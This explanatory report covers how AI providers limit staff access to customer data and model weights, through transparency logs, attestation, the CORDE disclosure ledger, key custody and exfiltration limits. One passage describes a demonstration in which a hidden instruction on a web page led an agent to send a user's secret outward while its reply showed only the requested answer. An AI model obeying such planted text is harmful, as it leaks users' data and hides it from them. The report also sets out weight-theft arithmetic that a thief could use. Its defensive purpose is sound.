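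The earlier formula for empty logs shows how much a transparency log adds. There, *c* was the chance that an improper access would leave an entry. For a customer reading the log, *c* is the chance that the access creates an event multiplied by the chance that the event survives until the customer sees it. Suppose, to take invented figures, that these chances are 50 and 80 per cent, so that *c* is 40 per cent. An empty log then lowers the customer's suspicion of improper access from 10 per cent to about 6.3 per cent. If a transparency log made every event survive, the suspicion would fall to 5.3 per cent. If Anthropic instead left survival at 80 per cent and made 90 per cent of accesses create an event, it would fall to 3.0 per cent. When staff have ways around the official tools, logging access by those routes is therefore likely to help more than protecting the entries that the tools create.

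Some specifications use "completeness" for a narrower property. *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (2026), a draft standard for recording when an AI system refuses a request, defines a "completeness invariant" under which every *logged* attempt has exactly one outcome. A similar rule would be useful for staff access. If the viewing tool logged each request to open a message and then logged the result, a request without a result would reveal a crash or a cut connection. But the rule would not detect an attempt that was never logged.

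### "Tamper-proof"

Anthropic's June terms promised a "tamper-proof log" that reviewers could not suppress or modify. Taken literally, "tamper-proof" means that nobody can alter the log. The operator of a transparency log can rewrite its files at any time, but customers can detect the rewriting. Anthropic's current description of access events as "tamper-evident" is more accurate.

Customers who have the beta can now partly check the promise about modifying entries by testing it for their own events. Anthropic's June description of Access Transparency included no transparency log, so customers then had to take the promise on trust. The June wording may also refer to an internal log behind the feed, which customers still can't inspect.

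The transparency log does not support the promise that reviewers cannot suppress an entry, because that promise concerns entries that were never made. The promise holds only if the reviewers' tools always create an event and reviewers have no other way to open the data. A provider could make a stronger claim by publishing a list of the tools that create events and the roles that can reach customer data without using those tools.

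### Why a website cannot skip the log

Engineers first deployed transparency logs more than a decade ago for Certificate Transparency, which deals with missing entries much better than an access log can. The bank's website shows each visitor a certificate, signed by a certificate authority, stating that a particular encryption key belongs to the bank. A careless or hacked authority might issue such a certificate to a criminal, who could then impersonate the site.

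Certificate Transparency records website certificates in public logs. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed promise to include it. Browsers including Chrome and Safari reject public certificates that arrive without enough of these promises. A criminal who fraudulently obtains a certificate for a bank's website can either log it, in which case the bank may find it and raise the alarm, or leave it unlogged and have these browsers reject it.

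Some newer systems are stricter than browsers. The Go Checksum Database records a hash for each published version of a package in the Go programming language. According to Valsorda, the standard download command verifies an inclusion proof for every package, whereas a browser accepts a log's promise to include an entry. A package missing from the log fails to install.

In both systems, the deception works only if the victim's software accepts something, and that software can require proof of logging first. When a staff member reads data, there is no such step, because an administrator who has the contract on screen needs nothing more from the bank.

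The bank can recognise a certificate it never ordered, but it usually cannot tell when a read is missing from its access log. Outsiders cannot add the missing entry either. Google's *Transparent Logging* distinguishes logs that outsiders can only read from logs to which they can also submit entries. Anyone who finds a suspicious certificate missing from the second kind of log can submit it. Anthropic's access events come from its own internal tools, so an employee who sees a colleague reading a contract in a debugger would have to report it some other way.

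### Making an unlogged read fail

Staff access would work like Certificate Transparency only if a system between the employee and the plain text blocked access without proof of a log entry.

The viewing tool could do this by creating the event, waiting for a signed checkpoint that covers it, and verifying the inclusion proof before displaying the message. The delay could be short. Valsorda's keyserver waits until a new key's entry is in the log before it updates the record used for lookups, and it can publish a new checkpoint every second. He added the log, the privacy protections and the rest of the transparency features in fewer than 500 lines of code. Anthropic's two-business-day delivery time therefore probably has little to do with the cryptography.

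However, an administrator could remove the check from the tool or use another tool. Preventing this would require software that outsiders can identify, as in CORDE, a design that ties disclosure to logging.

The customer's key service could also make the check. Suppose Anthropic encrypted the copies that people may review under a separate customer-managed key, which the automated safety systems never use. A read would then go as follows:

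1. The reviewer's tool records the event in the transparency log.
2. It sends the wrapped data key to the bank's external key manager, along with the event, the inclusion proof and a checkpoint that witnesses have countersigned.
3. The key manager verifies the proof and checks that nobody has used the same event before.
4. If everything is in order, it unwraps the data key for that one message.

An employee who skipped the log would get only encrypted text. Google already sends a reason with its requests to external key managers, so adding a proof would be a modest change. The separate key is essential because, without it, an employee could use a data key that the safety software had left in memory. Each message would also need its own data key, or an employee could open many messages after logging only one read.

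This arrangement could avoid giving the customer a veto over safety reviews if the key manager followed a fixed rule and released the key whenever the proof was valid. But a criminal customer would probably change the rule, and would learn of the investigation as soon as the request arrived. An independent company could run the key manager instead and tell the customer about the read after an agreed delay.

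The design would still not protect text in the inference server's memory. Also, if the log failed during a serious outage, engineers could not open the messages they needed to find the fault, so the provider would want an emergency route that works without a proof. An insider would want that route too, so the provider should at least require a second employee's approval and notify the customer each time someone uses it.

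## Hardware attestation of the software that handles the data

A logging rule is only as reliable as the software that applies it, and an administrator can usually change that software. Remote attestation lets a customer check which software will handle its data before sending any. The processor signs a statement of what it has loaded into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory, and the customer's application sends data only to software it recognises.

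### Checking a server before sending data

Say the bank's application is about to send the lawyer's contract to a model that runs in such an environment. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, and Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describe the core of the procedure. A typical version goes like this:

1. As the environment starts, the processor hashes the software and settings that it loads. Engineers call the result the measurement. It changes if anyone alters the program.
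2. The software inside creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private key there.
3. The bank's application connects and sends a random number that it will never use again.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, a hash of the public key and the random number. Each chip has its own signing key, and the chip's maker issues a certificate for it.
5. The application checks the signature, the certificate and the random number, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
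6. If everything matches, the application encrypts the contract so that only the software inside the environment can decrypt it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The hardware signs (*M*, H(*pk*), *n*), where *M* is the measurement, H(*pk*) is a hash of the public key and *n* is the random number. Without *n*, a provider could reuse an old report from a machine it had since changed. Without H(*pk*), a machine outside the protected area could pass on a genuine report with its own key attached and read whatever the bank sent.

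Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs). In the system Shiina and colleagues built, the measured software checks that the GPU is in protected mode before loading the model, so the bank's application does not have to.

A key service can use the same report to control access to stored data, by releasing a key only to software with the right measurement. In the earlier example of a read at 10:20, the employee's tool used a data key that the provider's system already had in memory. If the key service had released that key only into an attested environment, the tool could not have used it unless the approved software allowed it.

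### Data in use

Customer-managed keys don't protect the contract in the server's memory while the model works on it. On a server with a trusted execution environment, the hardware encrypts that memory, so an engineer who copied it would get only scrambled data. The engineer could instead change the serving software to save each prompt to a file, but that would change the measurement, and the bank's application would not connect.

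Approved software can still leak data. Shiina and colleagues point out that running a program in a protected environment does not restrict what it sends over the network or writes to disk. An approved program with a support console that displayed prompts to engineers would pass attestation every time. The customer therefore needs evidence of what the approved software can do, as well as evidence that it is running.

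### Confine or declare

CORDE, which Shiina and colleagues at the Japanese company Acompany published in November 2026, applies a rule they call "confine or declare". Data that comes from a user stays inside the protected environment unless the software first declares it by recording its exact contents, its recipient and the stated reason in a log that the user can read.

The rule allows some disclosure because a useful service needs it. An AI agent has to send search terms to a search engine, and a provider may need some information to investigate misuse or fix a fault.

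The rule also covers anything derived from the user's data, including summaries. In the earlier example, an engineer learned of the bank's planned purchase from an AI agent's answer. Anthropic's access log might not have recorded that answer. Under CORDE, the answer would need a log entry, and the bank could read the exact words the engineer received.

CORDE uses two services in separate trusted execution environments. The inference service runs the model, and the ledger service keeps the declarations. Each disclosure takes three steps:

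1. The inference service sends the declaration to the ledger.
2. The ledger adds it permanently to the log and confirms that it has done so.
3. The inference service sends the recorded content to the recorded recipient.

If the ledger does not confirm, no data is sent out. A programming library helps enforce this order by putting each user's data in a wrapper that ordinary code cannot open freely. Declaring the data produces a second kind of wrapper, and the functions that send data out accept only that kind. They also check the recipient and use each wrapper only once. A separate program checks for other ways data could get out, such as a function that writes a user's text to a file. It examined 41,622 low-level statements in under eight minutes.

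This addresses the omission that a transparency log cannot detect. In the earlier example, an administrator read the contract with a debugging tool that created no log entry. With CORDE, the tool would have to run inside the protected environment to see the text, and adding it would change the measurement. The bank's application would then not send prompts, and the ledger, which holds the key to stored conversations, would not release it to the altered software. The administrator could still retrieve the contract through the approved software, but that software would create a log entry before returning the text.

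### How CORDE keeps a provider to one log

A protected ledger does not by itself prevent a split view. The provider could run two genuine ledgers that both pass attestation, send declarations to one, and show the bank the other, which would be empty.

CORDE prevents this by having each ledger create a pair of signing keys inside its own environment. The public key identifies the ledger. Before sending data, the bank's application checks that the inference service is using the ledger with that key. When the bank later reads its records, it checks that their signatures lead back to the same key. With these checks, the bank doesn't need independent witnesses, but it has to trust the hardware.

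The ledger also numbers each user's declarations. When the bank asks for its records, the ledger signs the latest number together with a fresh random number from the bank. If the latest number is 12 and the bank receives only records 1 to 11, the check fails. An old signed response also fails, because it does not contain the new random number.

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with an agent that held a secret for a user. When the user asked for a café's opening hours, a hidden instruction on the café's web page tricked the agent into sending the secret to an outside address. The agent's reply gave only the opening hours, but the log contained the outgoing request, including the secret. The provider then had a second agent investigate inside the protected environment. CORDE logged the second agent's report before delivering it to the provider. The report identified the web page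 as the cause and left out the secret.

### What the measurements show

The main test used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The model, Qwen3-32B, ran on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with the GPU's protected mode on. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks with CORDE and the same tasks in a protected environment without it.

| | Without CORDE | With CORDE |
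|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds |
| Tasks completed successfully | 96 of 723 | 96 of 723 |
| Outside calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Time spent on declarations per task | None | 0.80 seconds |

The extra time was only 0.44 per cent, partly because the model was slow. If a faster system took 15 seconds per task and made the same number of calls, 0.8 seconds would add about 5 per cent, which is still modest. Both versions used a protected environment, so the comparison also excludes the overhead of the environment itself.

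In tests by Shiina and colleagues, all 13,402 outside calls matched a declaration in the log. When the researchers deliberately made the ledger fail, the calls did not go out. They do not claim a formal proof of security, and their tests could not reveal a route that nobody had thought to test.

### What CORDE assumes

CORDE's guarantee assumes that the hardware and its firmware keep the operator out, that someone trustworthy has reviewed the software, and that the system identifies users correctly. It does not cover timing and similar side channels, through which a program can reveal information without sending it, or anything a recipient does with the data afterwards.

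Shiina and colleagues also assume that a provider will not misbehave in ways that leave evidence. A dishonest provider could encrypt the text it declares so that only the provider could read it. The bank would see an unreadable entry and could complain, but it could not tell what data had left. The assumption is reasonable for a company that sells to banks, but less so for an employee who plans to resign soon.

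The bank can also lose its records if too many of the ledger's machines fail at once, because the log's keys are lost with them. The bank would then get an error when it asked for its history. It would not mistake the error for a clean record, but it could not tell whether the shutdown was accidental or deliberate. A bank that downloads its signed records every day would lose only those added since its last download.

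At 18.5 calls per task, an agent handling 10,000 tasks a day would produce about 185,000 declarations. Most would be for outside calls that the bank's own users had triggered. Each entry includes the recipient, so the bank could first check those addressed to the provider.

As with a key manager that checks log entries, a criminal customer would learn at once that a safety team was investigating, so a provider that adopted CORDE would probably want to delay some entries.

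CORDE also lets the provider decide how much to disclose. Shiina and colleagues see it as a complement to OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which limits each safety signal but, they note, leaves open how much multiple signals reveal together. They cite OpenAI's promised white paper with a publication date of 22 September 2026, so OpenAI did publish it.

### Who has read the code

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is trustworthy, so someone still has to read the program. If the source code is public and its build is reproducible, anyone can compile an identical file and calculate the measurement independently. If the provider publishes only the compiled program, an expert can still calculate the measurement, but finding a hidden function is much harder.

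Even in CORDE, the automatic check does not cover all of the software. Users have to trust that vLLM, the open-source program that runs the model, does not send data out or mix one user's data with another's. They also have to trust the code that handles logins and the connection to the ledger. A bank would probably hire a specialist to review these unchecked parts.

Many providers will not publish their serving software. If a provider releases only the software's measurement, which is a hash, the bank can confirm that the matching program is running but not what it does. Imamura, who also works at Acompany, proposes a form of property-based attestation for this case. The customer receives evidence that the program has passed a particular test, without seeing the program.

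The method uses two other programs, a builder and an auditor, which run in trusted execution environments and are open to public inspection. Let *S* be the secret source code and *C* the settings for compiling it:

- The builder compiles *S* and issues a certificate linking H(*S*) and H(*C*) to the measurement *B* of the finished program.
- The auditor tests *S* and issues a certificate linking H(*S*) and H(*C*) to the test settings and the result.

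The bank obtains the measurement *M* of the running server in the usual way. It then checks that the published builder and auditor issued the two certificates, that both contain the same H(*S*) and H(*C*), and that *B* equals *M*. If all three checks pass, the running program came from the source code that produced the test result.

A useful test for the bank would show that customer text cannot flow to an unapproved output, and Imamura gives a similar example. But a developer could run 20 audits and show only the most favourable one, so Imamura advises customers to specify the audits they require. His prototype demonstrates only the auditor's half of the method, by running a security scanner called Bandit on Python scripts. More work is needed before it could certify a whole AI service.

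The same approach can apply to secret weights. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer and an auditor each encrypted their material for an attested environment, which ran the auditor's benchmark on the model. The environment then signed a statement linking the score to hashes of the model and the benchmark. A user could later confirm that a reply came from the model that received that score.

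Processing 100,000 tokens with this prototype cost $5.80 in the protected environment, against $2.61 on a comparable ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. Running without a GPU raised the cost about 22-fold, and the protection roughly doubled it again. Newer protected hardware can use GPUs. The link between model and benchmark score would reveal a provider that tested one model and served another, but the score is not evidence about who can read a prompt.

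### Updates and changes after startup

Every software update produces a new measurement. A bank cannot review a new version each week, so in practice its application would accept any version that the provider has published in a transparency log. A provider that wanted to spy on one bank would then have to publish the altered version where researchers could find it. If the application accepted any version that the provider had signed, the provider could sign an altered version for that bank alone, and nobody else would see it.

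Updates can also expose data by accident. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives the example of an ordinary cloud service whose new version starts logging sensitive data, and researchers have no way to detect the change. Publishing the software makes such mistakes discoverable but doesn't guarantee that anyone will look before it goes into use. A provider sometimes needs to install a security fix within hours, long before an outside reviewer could finish reading it.

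The basic measurement covers what the hardware loaded at startup. According to Imamura, some systems extend it by hashing each file the machine opens later and adding the hash to a register the operator cannot rewrite. The customer then has to check those files too.

Hardware attestation can miss changes to a system's settings. The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, in which an altered configuration did not show in the attestation fields that the researcher inspected. Nobody reported a compromise of the live service. Apple paid the researcher $150,000, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The researcher could test the system because Apple had published the tools for doing so, and a similar flaw in a closed system might have lasted longer.

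### The chip maker and the building

Every check starts from the chip maker's certificate. A dishonest maker, or a thief with its signing keys, could certify a fake environment. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes one precaution: for components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two separate vendors.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the whole procedure separately on different makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which result to believe. This makes a false result easier to detect, but it puts the secret data on more machines, and one compromised environment is enough to leak it.

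The hardware's maker and the host may also be the same company. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for which Amazon both runs the machines and signs the attestation. A bank that worries about Amazon's staff would get better evidence from AMD or Intel chips, whose makers do not run the data centre.

In 2025, researchers demonstrated physical attacks on current hardware of this kind that could forge attestation reports. In response, Imamura proposes that a neutral party with no reason to cheat either side host the machines, and he considers large cloud companies natural candidates. A developer that runs its own data centre has physical access to the machines and sometimes a motive to cheat.

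The companies that sell these services rely on controlling physical access to the machines. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) cites several layers of physical security at its data centres. Apple keeps an append-only record of the Google hardware it uses and does not rely on the protected environment alone to stop privileged access. These measures are sensible, but the customer cannot check them with an attestation report. A buyer should ask which physical attacks the chip maker excludes from its guarantee and what the provider does about them.

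### Services already in use

**Apple Private Cloud Compute** handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and it gives outsiders the most to inspect. The user's device checks each server's measurement against a public transparency log, according to Converge Digest. Apple publishes the finished programs and offers research tools. According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024), researchers can use these tools to check the log, start a release on their own Mac and modify it, but Apple has released source code only for selected components.

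In June 2026, Apple announced that it would extend the service to Google's cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. It promised researchers the same access but said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a commentary, objects that there is no reproducible build, so nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source matches the running program. That is a fair criticism of the source code, but researchers can still examine the published programs directly, although this is slower.

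**Google Private AI Compute** runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. Google says its staff have no administrative access to user data, even in emergencies. In the November 2025 release, Google compared its servers' measurements with internal reference values and gave approved servers a secret key. The phone communicated only with servers that proved they had this key, so users depended on Google's own checks for much of the system.

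Google published hashes of the programs in a public ledger. An outsider could notice that a program had changed but could not learn from its hash what the program did. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that Google hired, spent 100 person-days reviewing the overall design and selected components. It found that the relay that hides users' network addresses had a timing weakness that could identify users under certain conditions. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users makes the timing hard to interpret.

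**Meta Private Processing** lets WhatsApp users send messages to an AI model, for example to summarise them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the phone compares the server's measurement with a ledger kept by another company, which NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on the service identifies as Cloudflare. This makes it harder for Meta to change the list of approved software unnoticed. Meta has since used the system for WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, which launched on 13 May 2026, according to AI CERTs.

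The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues in Private Processing before its launch, eight of them serious (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025). One of the serious issues was that attestation did not guarantee freshness, which the random number in the procedure above is meant to provide. The firm also found that outsiders could not reproduce the software images, which made independent review harder. Meta resolved most of the issues before launch, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws*. A system can use good hardware and still check attestation incorrectly, so a bank should have an expert test how an application does these checks.

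**Azure confidential inferencing** is Microsoft's version for businesses. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview* announced a 2024 trial with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, in which only protected environments could decrypt the recordings. Its status at the end of 2026 is unclear. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* says the design is built partly on open-source hardware and software, which outsiders can read. It also says customers can build their own service on protected GPU machines. A bank could do this with an openly available model and choose the software and the expected measurement itself, but it would need Anthropic's agreement to run Claude that way.

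The first three services are for consumers, so none of them would protect the contract that the bank's lawyer sends to an AI model for businesses. According to Shiina and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on similar protection. OpenAI has not yet disclosed the design of its Private Inference, so it is not yet clear whether a bank's own application will be able to check the measurement or will have to accept OpenAI's word that the check succeeded.

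## Model weights held by their own developer

Customer-held keys and attested hardware limit a provider's access to data that belongs to someone else, but model weights belong to the developer. Its staff create them, change them and load them many times a day to train, test and serve the model. No customer could reasonably hold a key that blocks all of this work.

Encryption also does not cover every copy of the weights, because they first exist unencrypted in the training cluster's memory. A key protects only the copies that the developer chooses to encrypt with it, and even a complete record of the key's use would not reveal a checkpoint that someone had saved elsewhere before encryption.

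### Who could hold the key

A key to the weights can still limit some people's access, depending on who holds it and what the holder demands before releasing it.

| | Developer holds the key against its cloud host | Outside custodian holds a share of a split key | Key service releases the key only to attested software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose access it limits | The host's staff, for stored files | The developer's staff, when they load encrypted weights | Engineers on inference servers, at the developer and the host |
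| What an outsider sees | Nothing | The custodian sees each request | The software's measurement, if the developer publishes it |
| Effect on research | Slight delay | Severe, unless checkpoints are exempt | Researchers can run only approved programs |
| Effect in an emergency | New servers cannot start if the key service fails | Repairs may wait for the custodian | Engineers cannot inspect memory or install an unapproved fix |
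| Status | Cloud companies sell it | Proposal | Designs and prototypes |

A developer that rents machines from Amazon or Google can use customer-managed keys, like any other cloud customer. The host then stores only an encrypted weights file. If the developer suspects a theft at the host, it can disable the key to prevent new servers from loading the model, although running servers keep their copies in memory. Where the host runs the model, as Amazon does on Bedrock, the host's software needs standing permission to decrypt the weights. The arrangement doesn't restrict the developer's own staff, because their employer controls the key.

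**A split key.** Splitting a key gives an outsider a say without giving it the weights. Let the key *K* be a number. The developer picks a random number *a* and a prime *p*, and computes three shares from

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax* mod *p*,

where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. The shares are *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). These are points on a line, and two points are enough to determine it, so any two shares reveal *K*. A single share is compatible with every possible value of *K*.

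With *p* = 11, *K* = 7 and *a* = 5, the shares are 1, 6 and 0. Someone who has the shares 1 and 6 can see that the line rises by 5 at each step. Going back one step from 1 gives −4, which is 7 mod 11. Real keys use far larger numbers, but the method is the same. The developer could hold one share and give the other two to separate custodians. It would then need at least one custodian's share to load the weights, and could still load them if the other custodian failed.

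If the developer reassembles *K* for the first load, it can keep a copy and never ask the custodian again. Known cryptographic methods let the holders decrypt jointly without reassembling the key, but with envelope encryption the result is still a data key, which an engineer could save and reuse without the custodian.

A custodian would also struggle to judge the requests. If 2,000 groups of servers each restarted once a week, it would receive about 286 requests a day and would have to approve them automatically, since it could not tell a restart from a theft. Custody makes more sense for a copy that nobody should load, such as a backup or a withdrawn model, because even a single request would need an explanation. No leading AI developer appears to have announced an outside custodian for its weights.

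A key service can release the key to the weights, like a key to customer data, only to attested software. If the approved program can answer prompts but has no function for exporting weights, an engineer with full rights on the machine can read only encrypted memory. Anthropic published a design paper on confidential inference in 2025, and CORDE and a prototype by Schnabl and colleagues both ran models on hardware that supports such attestation and memory encryption.

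Protecting weights from the developer's own administrators is harder, because an administrator who can edit the key service's list of approved programs can add one that writes the weights to a disk. Someone outside that administrator's control therefore needs to guard the list. A custodian who holds a share of the key could do this by releasing the share only to programs whose measurements are on a published list. This would be a much better use of a custodian than approving restarts.

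The controls that protect weights on inference servers don't suit research, because researchers write new programs every day and many of those programs need to read or change the weights directly. The developer could restrict the copies on its inference servers and still have equally good copies on its research cluster, which a thief would then target.

### Two-party authorization in practice

Developers mostly rely on internal controls. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended that nobody have persistent access to critical systems. Employees would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted this rule to cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy advanced models.

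Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released alongside the model Claude Opus 4, describes a working system for controlling staff access to model weights. An engineer who needs the weights signs in with a physical security key and writes a justification. A second person authorizes the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically.

Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights stops someone who has stolen one employee's password, and it stops an employee from granting himself access. It also records who asked, who approved, and why. But the approver judges only the request, so a researcher with a plausible project can obtain access honestly and then misuse it without an accomplice. An approver who sees many similar requests from trusted colleagues will probably refuse very few.

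The time limit also offers only partial protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that, by February 2026, privileged cloud accounts had to sign in again every hour. This makes stolen credentials stop working soon. But an hour at ten gigabits per second is enough to copy 4.5 terabytes, so a thief with authorized access could finish copying the weights well within the hour if nothing else slowed the transfer.

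Change management addresses the risk that an engineer, without opening the weights file, alters the serving software so that it sends the weights somewhere. In 2025, Anthropic required extra reviews for some changes to the relevant code, cryptographic signatures on every change and a designated team for the critical parts. It also used Claude to help review routine changes, especially minor updates to work that a person had already approved. This is sensible for productivity, but a malicious engineer would presumably try to make a harmful change look routine.

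In October 2024, Anthropic planned further precautions that its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). One was to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. This may be the most valuable control, because employees who can work without the weights file don't need permission to open it. Another was to plant fake weights files and raise an alarm when anyone accesses them. The decoys would catch an intruder or a curious employee, but probably not a researcher who works with the real file every week.

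The controls had exceptions, and in its 2025 report Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps. Every large company has such exceptions, but a customer who reads that access requires two people cannot tell how often someone can get access alone.

### Two hundred days

Because weights are large, a developer can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves the systems that hold them. If a model's weights fill one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and a thief can send out five gigabytes a day unnoticed, the theft takes 200 days. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, so a developer could replace a model before the thief finished copying it.

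A thief who can shrink the file first will need less time. Ordinary compression doesn't help much, because trained weights look nearly random. Storing each number at lower precision helps far more and often reduces the model's quality only a little. A thief could also train a smaller model to imitate the large one and steal that instead, but this would need a lot of computing time inside the developer's cluster. The sizes below are illustrative.

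| What the thief sends out | Size | Time at 5 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights at 16 bits per number | 1,000 GB | 200 days |
| The same, compressed by 30 per cent without loss | 700 GB | 140 days |
| 8 bits per number | 500 GB | 100 days |
| 4 bits per number | 250 GB | 50 days |
| A much smaller imitation | 50 GB | 10 days |

The theft takes *Sr*/(*nu*) days, where *S* is the file's size, *r* is the fraction that remains after shrinking it, *n* is the number of routes and *u* is the unnoticed daily outflow per route. Four routes carrying five gigabytes a day each would move the 4-bit copy in 12.5 days. A limit on each machine is therefore much weaker than a limit on the total.

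How low the limit can go depends on how much data has to leave for legitimate reasons. A model's answers take up little space. If a service produces ten billion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes of text each, it sends out 40 gigabytes. A daily limit of 50 gigabytes would leave at most ten for a thief, who would need 100 days to take the full weights. He could go faster only by displacing customers' answers, which customers would notice. It is harder to set a low limit for research clusters, because researchers move datasets and results around and sometimes have a legitimate reason to copy a checkpoint, the file the limit is supposed to protect, to another data centre.

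In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and regarded them as more experimental than its other controls. It hoped eventually to set them low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems could hardly finish before being detected. Building the limits also forced the company to find out how data was leaving. In February 2026, when it described its weights as "multi-terabyte", Anthropic claimed only that the limits made a large theft slower and easier to detect. It has understandably not published the rate, since a thief who knew it would copy data just below it. Without the rate, an outsider cannot do the division above for a real model.

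The 200-day figure also holds only if the data leaves over the monitored network. A thumb-sized drive can hold a terabyte. An employee who could copy the weights to a drive in a data centre, or a cloud technician who could remove one of the host's disks, would not need to send anything over the network. Anthropic has rules about where its software may store weights and which devices may connect to the systems that contain them, but the physical security of rented machines depends on their owner.

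### Which insiders the protection covers

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, is meant to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and some insiders. Its 2025 report divides insiders by their access:

- A **basic insider** has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
- A **sophisticated insider** has persistent access to such systems, or can request time-limited access.

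ASL-3 covers basic insiders and excludes sophisticated ones. These labels are misleading because the definitions do not mention skill. An employee who can request the weights counts as sophisticated, while even a highly skilled hacker without that ability counts as basic. The exclusion therefore applies to everyone who can use the two-party system as intended. Anthropic still applies its controls to these people but does not claim that the controls would stop them.

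Until 14 May 2025, the exclusion was narrower. The policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's note on the amendment. The company called the change minor. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model that same month, and some critics suspected that it would otherwise have missed its own standard. The timing fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it, and Anthropic may have just noticed that it had promised more than anyone could deliver.

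In February 2026, Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders, saying that defending against them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". It kept this exclusion in its August risk report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the report. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard. The blogger also counts ten listed controls, six of which have redacted caveats, with no indication of which six. In the February list, a redaction was visible beside only one control, two-party authorization.

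According to the same account, Anthropic expects the problem to get harder for three reasons. New computing capacity is coming online at hosts with uneven security, and models are improving faster than defences. Stealing weights also becomes relatively more attractive as the company closes other ways of getting at a model's abilities, through stricter customer checks and limits on zero data retention. This last reason complicates the 2026 dispute, because the retention rule that exposes more customer text to possible staff access may also increase the incentive to steal weights.

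Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that even malicious employees with the highest level of access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and that the controls should bind the chief executive as well. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation unless it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. By contrast, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that before version 3.0, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not put the required mitigations in place in time.

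To guard against insider threats, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. If this works, it could catch a researcher who gets access legitimately and then uses it in an unusual way. The logs would also be the best available evidence about weight access, but Anthropic itself would hold them.

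### The cloud hosts' staff

In late 2025, a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was probably in breach of its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams, because it had not protected Claude's weights from the cloud companies' employees. The weights run in many ordinary data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which have reasons to want a competitor's model. With a senior executive's backing, a team at one of these companies could get unlimited physical access to a machine and, if competent, could probably extract the unencrypted weights. The critic thought an attempt unlikely because of the legal and commercial risk.

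Anthropic employees gave two answers. One was that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. The other was that the scenario falls outside the policy, because the May amendment excluded sophisticated insiders, and that group includes people at a host who have authorized access to weights.

Much of the argument then was about what "insider" meant. The critic pointed out that the policy's list of attackers refers to "internal employees", and thought hardly any reader would take that to include an Amazon executive. The employee who defended the broader reading replied that security specialists commonly use "insider" for anyone with authorized access, and doubted that thousands of people at the hosts had such access to the weights. But the policy's definition refers to access to *systems that process* weights, and a data-centre technician may be able to reach the machine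 without permission to read what is on it. The employee conceded that he was not sure why the definition was worded that way and said he would argue for a clearer one.

As a further defence, Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own operators have no way to log in and read a customer's data, and NCC Group reviewed the design without finding a gap that would undermine this claim. The design protects well against a curious technician but less well against a team with physical access to a machine for a month, and it covers only one of the hosts.

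The critic seems right that the wording was ambiguous. The February 2026 report did not settle it, because it repeats the definition without specifying whose employees count as insiders. It is easier to believe that the hosts' staff are insiders, which would mean Anthropic makes no claim to stop those with access to the systems. Otherwise, Anthropic would be claiming to be highly protected against a corporate espionage team working for the building's owner.

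Under its 2025 standard, Anthropic required its hosts to have equivalent controls, including role-based access, code review by several people, protection against their own insiders, audit logs, and approval before access to a deployed model. These are the right requirements, but the public has not seen how any of the hosts meets them, and the logs would belong to the host whose staff are in question.

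### RAND's levels and other developers' claims

A common scale would make these claims easier to compare. The research organisation RAND published one in 2024, with five security levels defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
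| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

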